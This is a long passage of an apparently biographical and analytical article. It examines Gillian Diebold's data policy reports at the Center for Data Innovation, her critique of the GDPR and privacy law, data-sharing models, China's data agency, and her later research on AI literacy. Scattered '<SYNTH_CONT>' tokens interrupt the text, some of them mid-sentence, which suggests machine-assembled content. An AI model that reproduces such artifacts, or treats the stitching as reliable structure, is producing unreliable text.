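Data that a company never collects cannot be leaked, sold or used against the person it describes. Privacy advocates think this matters most for the groups Diebold wanted to help. According to an article carried by Transcend, companies and government agencies collect personal information from marginalised communities and use it in discriminatory ways, and people can lose jobs and credit as a result. Color Of Change, a racial justice group, joined 40 advocacy groups in urging Congress to put civil rights at the centre of privacy law. It also warned that people already use internet-connected cars and household appliances to harass and monitor others.

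The trade in data makes it hard for people to judge these risks. *The untamed and discreet role of data brokers in surveillance capitalism* describes consumers as largely unaware of how brokers combine, analyse and sell information about them. CSIS (2023), a Washington think tank on foreign and security policy, adds that brokers could pass the data to hostile governments and calls unchecked collection a national security weakness.

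In her 2022 report, Diebold cites the "paradox of exposure", a phrase from the scholars Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. It means that the groups with the most to gain from appearing in data may also face the greatest risk from it. Undocumented immigrants are one of her examples. But she also describes "unwarranted" privacy fears as an obstacle to closing the divide, even though an immigrant who avoids a government survey may have good reason to.

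Diebold and Castro's best argument against privacy law is that researchers who must get permission from everyone they study may turn to people who are easier to reach, which again leaves the hard-to-reach out of the data. Their housing example is weaker. Federal rules prevent the housing department from reporting a tenant's on-time rent payments to credit agencies without the tenant's consent, even though reporting them could improve the tenant's credit score. But a tenant who would benefit can consent, and the department could make consenting easier without taking away the choice.

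They also acknowledge in their conclusion that collecting more data without improving its quality "will create needless surveillance". Earlier in the report, they had told policymakers to avoid labelling data-driven technology "surveillance technology". Better quality would not remove the concern, since a more accurate gunshot detector or face scanner is also better at surveillance.

### What the GDPR allows

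In their boldest claim, Diebold and Castro conclude that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, in effect bars firms from doing "anything new and innovative with data". They write that the law requires data minimization and that firms need consent to use the data for a new purpose. Their source for the rule is a glossary on the website of the EU's data protection supervisor.

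The law itself is more flexible. Article 5 prohibits further use of data only when the new purpose is incompatible with the original one. Article 6 lists what a firm must consider in judging compatibility, including how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people and whether safeguards such as encryption are in place. The law treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes, provided there are safeguards, and its preamble interprets research broadly to include privately funded work and technological development. The law does not cover truly anonymous data. The minimization rule requires data to be "adequate" as well as limited to what is necessary, so a hospital cannot use it to justify keeping records too thin to treat a patient properly.

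They also complain that firms must assess the risks of high-risk data processing but not its benefits. The law does not require a separate assessment of benefits, but firms must judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, which is hard to do without considering its benefits.

The claim therefore misdescribes the law, but the GDPR can still perpetuate a data divide. A lender that wants to check whether its software treats an ethnic minority unfairly needs to know which applicants belong to that minority, and Article 9 tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a narrow exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Diebold and Castro could have asked for similar exceptions, which would fix the problem without abolishing data minimization.

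### Reception

The Center promoted the 2022 report with a webinar on 30 August. Denice Ross, the U.S. Chief Data Scientist, gave the keynote, according to ITIF's *New Report Warns of Emerging “Data Divide,” Calls for Policy Action*. Diebold moderated a panel with speakers from Citi Ventures, Microsoft, LGBT Tech and Arizona State University's American Indian Policy Institute. None represented a privacy organisation. Diebold discussed the webinar on a ThinkTech programme in September and the data divide on an ITSPmagazine podcast in October.

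Deiglmeier (2022), in *The 'data divide' is a new form of injustice*, used the term differently, for the gap between corporations, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars on their ability to use data, and civil society, which lacks access. If companies collect more data about a poor neighbourhood and keep it to themselves, Diebold's gap may narrow while Deiglmeier's widens.

In November, Diebold summarised her case in an op-ed for the syndication service InsideSources. The Butler Eagle, among other outlets, ran it as *Better data collection will reduce digital inequalities*. She argued that some services work badly for underrepresented groups because developers have too little data about them, and that critics who call data collection intrusive were blocking the solution. Under the title *What are the pros and cons of data collection?*, the Colorado Springs Gazette paired a version with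 a "counterpoint" by Spence Purnell of the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, but Purnell also opposed restrictive privacy laws.

In December 2022, Diebold appeared on a Center panel about the global data divide with a data specialist from UN Women and a professor of information security from Royal Holloway, University of London. One topic was weather data. Countries that collect little of it get less accurate climate predictions and less effective disaster warnings, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Does the Data Divide Impact Global Policy Challenges* (2022). On 6 March 2023, she spoke at a meeting of Civil 20, which brings civil society groups together around the G20. Two days later, the Center suggested one improvement to the EU's draft rules on population statistics, which was that they do more about the data divide. The EU's member governments adopted their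 position on those rules in 2025.

### What became of the proposals

The federal commission does not appear to exist. A House committee approved a national privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it, and a successor stalled in 2024. Meanwhile, states kept passing the separate laws that Diebold and Castro wanted Congress to override. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025, contains a stricter form of the rule Diebold and Castro wanted to eliminate. It lets companies collect only the data they reasonably need to provide a product or service the customer has requested.

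The digital divide programmes they held up as a model have also struggled. In 2023 they described "near-universal acceptance" of the case for widespread internet access. The Affordable Connectivity Program, which helped more than 20 million households pay for broadband, ran out of money in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump called the Digital Equity Act unconstitutional, and the Commerce Department cancelled grants under it. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance sued after losing its grant.

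Diebold had criticised the federal race categories for overlooking people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, and in March 2024 the White House budget office added a category for them, as she had wanted. In January 2025 Trump revoked the order that had created the Equitable Data Working Group, whose work she had wanted the Federal Data Strategy to build on. He also issued an order on gender, after which agencies removed questions about gender identity from several federal surveys. In 2022 Diebold had called data collection a bipartisan issue but warned that the party in power influences which data the government collects. Her warning has held up better than her claim of bipartisanship. Privacy law played no part in the removal of the gender identity questions.

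## Data strategy in 2023 and the move to academic research

Closing the data divide mostly means collecting data that nobody has yet, but in 2023 Diebold wrote more and more about existing data that its holders do not share, and how a national government should respond. She published a commentary and three reports on this between April and October, and co-signed a filing on AI policy in July.

### Learning from China

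In *The United States Can Learn from China's New National Data Administration*, published on 12 April 2023, Diebold presented a planned Chinese agency as a partial example for the US government. The agency was to coordinate data across industries and government departments. Diebold admired this coordination but condemned China's surveillance of its citizens and its nationalising of personal data that private companies had collected. She argued that China treated data as an economic resource, while American politicians talked mostly about privacy and urged companies to collect less data.

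Her main example was medicine, since companies developing drugs for rare diseases need large amounts of sensitive data. Until the United States had a national plan, she wanted the health department to set up a partnership for sharing data across the industry. She also suggested that the housing department help property developers build "smart city" technology into new projects, but did not explain what residents would gain.

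Diebold said politicians' claims about the sale of Americans' data were unjustified. Companies do sell such data, and in September she herself listed data brokers as one way American organisations share it.

The coordination Diebold admired may be hard to separate from the control she condemned. The National Data Bureau answers to China's economic planning commission, according to *What does China's newly launched National Data Bureau mean to China*, and this supports her view of the bureau as an economic project. But a June 2023 essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, describes a strategy in which the party-state controls and exploits data of every kind for its own ends.

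China's new data agency opened only in October 2023, according to The Star's *China launches new data agency* (2023), so Diebold was judging it by its announced tasks. By September she was describing it less favourably than in April. She cited it as an example of data policy that serves social control, and wrote that it made large internet platforms give the government data without getting any back. That makes it a poor model for giving companies more access to data, which was her aim in April.

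### The filing on AI priorities

Diebold signed the Center's July filing to the White House science office, *Comments to OSTP on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with Sean Davis Jr of ITIF's clean energy centre and Hodan Omaar. Her signature makes the filing better evidence of her views than an unsigned one would be, although it does not identify who drafted which answer.

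The three writers rejected comparisons of AI to aviation or nuclear weapons, which others had used to argue for international oversight. They wrote that AI is more like the ability to do nuclear physics. Governments control nuclear weapons but not physics, and they license pilots without making them disclose their brain activity. The writers concluded that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

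This works well where the harm depends on the use. The same model may do little harm when it drafts letters and a great deal when it decides who gets a loan, and the officials who supervise lending already know what to look for. But an AI system, unlike physics, is also a product that a company can test before selling. Governments also control enriched uranium long before anyone makes a weapon from it. The pilot's licence is an odd choice of example, because it checks general competence before any particular flight.

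The three repeated the call in *Digital Equity 2.0* for one national privacy law, and said that it should not include data minimization. They argued that start-ups cannot know at the start which data will prove valuable, and that developers could not have trained many of today's AI systems under strict minimization rules. The second claim may well be true, but a privacy advocate could still object that many of the people whose data was used for training never agreed to it.

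The White House had also asked how AI affects greenhouse gas emissions. In response, the filing cites a 2020 estimate by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC that AI could cut the carbon intensity of the world economy by 1.5 to 4 percent by 2030, but it leaves out the electricity that AI uses.

Diebold and her co-signatories used the Boston school bus case more carefully in the filing than she did in her commentary on human oversight twelve days later. They accepted Goodman's conclusion that such systems gain legitimacy by involving the community throughout. They also asked for a five-year federal plan for AI education. They defined AI literacy as understanding how AI works, how to solve problems with it and what its consequences are. They blamed "myths" online and in the media for Americans' fear of AI.

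### Five data policies compared

Diebold's *Comparing Data Policy Priorities Around the World* (5 September 2023) sets out what five governments want from data and how they pursue it:

| Place | Main aim, in Diebold's account | One of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| China | A strong data economy under state control | Operators of critical systems must store important data inside the country |
| India | Modernisation and development | A draft framework for sharing data that is not about identifiable people |
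| Singapore | Attracting businesses | Sample contracts for companies that share data |
| United Kingdom | Competitiveness, with privacy | Open Banking, which makes banks provide data in a standard format so that others can build services on it |
| European Union | Individual rights within a single market | "Data altruism", the donation of data for the public good |

She left out the United States because it had no consistent national approach, but she recommended that it borrow from the others. She wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law that treats sensitive data more strictly than other data and does not let individuals sue. She also recommended that the government set up a National Data Foundation to invest in data, much as the country invests in science, and to write standards for sharing it. She said the country should also oppose limits on moving data across borders.

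The comparison covers governments' laws and stated aims, not how much data people share in each place or what they achieve with it, so it cannot establish that looser rules lead to more innovation. The laws of two countries she treats favourably also weaken the case for her advice. Singapore's law lets people sue companies that break it. Britain kept the GDPR's data minimization rule after leaving the EU, and Open Banking operates alongside that rule. She also wrote that India had yet to pass a data protection law, although it had enacted one in August and her own footnote cites it as a 2023 act.

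The AI Now Institute (2023), a research group often critical of the technology industry, disputed the idea that each region has one simple "model" of data governance, because much in each region remains unsettled. Diebold partly agreed. She called the policies fluid and said in Marketplace's *How countries around the world shape their data policy* (2023) that nobody can really classify data policy as one thing or another.

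In that interview, which Marketplace published on 25 September, Diebold praised Britain for trying to pursue privacy and innovation together, to "drive in both lanes at once". She called the United States close to a "blank slate" and recommended the same approach there. But she also advised putting more effort into data sharing and cross-border flows, because privacy legislation had stalled and other countries already led on it. Other countries' lead is a weak reason for that choice, because Americans would benefit from a good privacy law even if theirs were the last country to pass one. They would also need it more once organisations shared more of their data.

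### Why organisations keep data to themselves

In *Overcoming Barriers to Data Sharing in the United States* (25 September 2023), Diebold grouped the obstacles as legal, social, technical and economic. The legal obstacles are mainly five federal laws covering government agencies, banks, health care, schools and online services for children under 13. She described local homelessness programmes that each keep their own records and often cannot share them with the federal housing department, partly because of jurisdictional rules and the difficulty of anonymising the records.

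Her best example concerns a technical obstacle. In 2005 Google and the transit agency in Portland, Oregon, developed a common format for public transport timetables, which lets cities put their schedules into services such as Google Maps. Timetables are not personal data, so sharing them required no change to privacy law.

The economic obstacle is the "tragedy of the anticommons", in which so many people own a piece of something that nobody can assemble the whole. Suppose a researcher needs the records of fifty patients with a rare disease, and ten hospitals have five each. Each hospital would have to pay to prepare its data and accept the legal risk, while most of the benefit would go to others. The hospitals may sensibly refuse, in which case the dataset would never be assembled.

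Diebold was harshest about the social obstacle, writing of "privacy fanatics" who spread myths about data sharing. She and Han had earlier blamed "unfounded concerns" for the failure of InBloom, a schools data project, but she now admitted that it had suffered from a "glaring lack of community dialogue". Her remedy was data literacy programmes that would "promote positive perceptions of data and data sharing". A programme with that goal is closer to advertising than to education, since a parent who fully understood a project like InBloom might still refuse to join it.

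She also asked Congress to create a task force to loosen the existing laws, and asked federal agencies to provide model contracts and help with common standards. Her proposal for data donation is better than most of these proposals because it leaves the choice with the individual. Banks must already send customers privacy notices explaining how to opt out of some data sharing, and she wanted the notices to offer a way to donate data too.

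Surprisingly, she also suggested that the health department might find more cases in which health care providers should open records to outside researchers without patients' prior authorisation. In the same passage, she acknowledged that some might find the EU's Data Act extreme because it makes companies give data to public bodies in cases of "exceptional need", but she expressed no similar reservation about sharing records without patients' permission.

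### Six ways of sharing data

Diebold's last report for the Center was *Exploring Data-Sharing Models to Maximize Benefits From Data*. ITIF lists it under 2 October 2023, though the document itself is dated 16 October. It covers six arrangements:

| Model | How it works | Diebold's example |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Organisations or individuals share data under an agreement | 23andMe customers volunteer genetic data for research |
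| Consortium | Members pool their data, and only members can use it | Universities, companies and government labs share language data |
| Trust | An independent trustee decides who may use people's data | UK Biobank |
| Cooperative | The people who supply the data own the organisation and bargain together | Gig drivers pool data about their work |
| Federated analytics | The data stays where it is, and only results leave | A drug company and a software firm analyse genetic databases |
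| Cooperative research agreement | A federal lab gives a partner data, staff time or facilities, but no money | Cloud companies host federal weather data |

More than 500,000 people have donated genetic data to UK Biobank. Researchers around the world may use the data in anonymised form if the Biobank grants them access. Diebold says the Biobank has a duty to act for the benefit of the British public. Donors therefore have to trust the Biobank to judge research projects instead of judging each one themselves.

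Federated analytics reduces the need for trust. If one hospital reports that 10 of its 40 patients recovered and another reports 30 of 60, a researcher learns that 40 of 100 recovered without seeing anyone's record. Diebold wrote that this can work without revealing any specific patient's data. However, a hospital with only one such patient would disclose that patient's outcome, so the system also needs a minimum group size or deliberate blurring of results. She considered the method costly and unproven at scale, and warned against treating it as a "silver bullet".

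Later events weakened her 23andMe example. The company disclosed in October 2023 that hackers had obtained customers' data, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2025. The bankruptcy left people who had volunteered their DNA for research unsure who would own it next. A contract with a company protects customers much less than a trustee with a duty to them would.

Companies have their own reasons not to share data. Diebold began from the fact that data is "nonrivalrous", meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for others, but she acknowledged that sharing it can reduce the owner's profit. A shop's sales records, for example, are worth less to the shop once its competitors have them. She thought a consortium could overcome this problem by growing until membership was worth more than secrecy, and she advised new consortia to offer incentives to join early. Sharing data can also help competitors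 fix prices, so she asked the antitrust authorities for guidance.

Diebold paid less attention to the danger of state control. She defined a data trust as having an independent trustee, but she wanted the federal health, education and environment agencies to set up programmes to "create and operate" trusts. An agency that also regulates schools or pays for health care is hardly independent of the people in its records.

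According to DataGovHub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, the United States is now imitating China's centralised approach to data, which puts privacy, security and democratic accountability at risk. A version from CIGI, a Canadian think tank, calls on Congress to forbid a single dataset on all Americans. It also calls for a narrower "routine use" exception to the Privacy Act of 1974. The exception lets agencies share personal information for purposes compatible with the one for which it was collected. Diebold noted in 2023 that agencies often used it to share data with law enforcement, but she wanted the act to permit more sharing. None of her six recommendations on barriers would limit what agencies could do with the combined records.

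China has created official markets for data and lets companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) describes a top-down strategy that rewards local governments for making money from data and also serves intelligence and the military. Diebold was right that China would treat data as a serious economic resource. Her proposal for a National Data Foundation has had less success, and Omaar was still asking for one in March 2025, in *Comments to the Office of Science and Technology Policy*.

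### Talks on data and AI policy

In February 2023, Diebold spoke to Asia-Pacific officials about regulation that would "maximize the flow and impact of data". On 17 April, she discussed AI policy at a webinar hosted by Civil 20's technology working group. ITIF also lists the Center's June event on the Global South among her events but does not state her role.

The Internet Law & Policy Foundry hosted her July webinar with Omaar. At a Data Foundation webinar on 29 August, she connected the data divide to the federal government's readiness for AI.

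### Departure, Oxford and Penn State

Diebold appears to have left the Center in September 2023. Its 5 September report describes her in the present tense as a policy analyst. By 25 September, Tavenner (2023) was calling her a former analyst in *New Report Urges Policymakers to Address Barriers to Data Sharing*. Marketplace still introduced her as an analyst that day, perhaps because it had recorded the interview earlier. Her last two reports therefore came out after she had left.

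Diebold's Penn State profile listed her as a first-year doctoral student in April 2026, so she probably started in autumn 2025. She studies how people learn about AI, how institutions buy and adopt AI tools, and how education policy can help the public question AI's effects on society. She had already written about school purchasing in 2022 and co-signed the call for AI literacy in 2023. The profile's emphasis on corporate interests is new, but it does not show whether she still holds the views she argued at the Center. It lists no publications and gives neither the dates nor the subject of her Oxford master's degree.

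A political economy of AI literacy covers who pays for public education about AI, who writes it, who gains from it and what it omits. Companies are more likely to sponsor a course on writing better chatbot prompts, which is useful to pupils and also produces customers, than a course on when a school should refuse to buy a chatbot.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,539 pages of AI guidance for schools, issued by 35 states and Puerto Rico, and traces whom the guidance cited and who helped write it. Seventy-eight percent of the documents cited TeachAI and 44 percent cited Code.org, both nonprofits. Only five listed students as contributors, and none listed parents. The states' priorities were unrelated to their populations, resources or politics.

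A citation alone is weak evidence of influence, since an official may reach a view independently and then cite a group that shares it. But some states had copied TeachAI's model guidance almost word for word, which independent agreement is much less likely to explain. To connect this to corporate interests, a researcher would still have to establish who funds and directs the nonprofits.

Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, make a more ambitious theoretical argument, with less evidence. They examined four AI literacy frameworks, including Penn State's own, and concluded that all four train people to be careful consumers of AI but neglect people's role in governing it. They attribute this omission to the interests of the institutions that write such curricula, which they say are typically the ones that build AI. Yet the four frameworks come from the U.S. Department of Labor, a university,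 UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD, none of which is an AI company. Any corporate influence on those frameworks would have been indirect, through funding, advice or borrowed ideas, and Lund and Teel do not trace it.

Companies have an open interest in AI literacy. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have endorsed a bipartisan Senate bill to fund it in schools, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft Back Bill to Fund 'AI Literacy' in Schools*. The bill would award grants competitively to universities and nonprofits, which would give the companies less direct control over the lessons. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (2026) describes how learning researchers developed teaching materials in partnerships that include Google. One argument for involving the company is that its staff know the technology better than most teachers can. Research like Diebold's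 could test whether pupils would learn as much about Google's failures as about its products.
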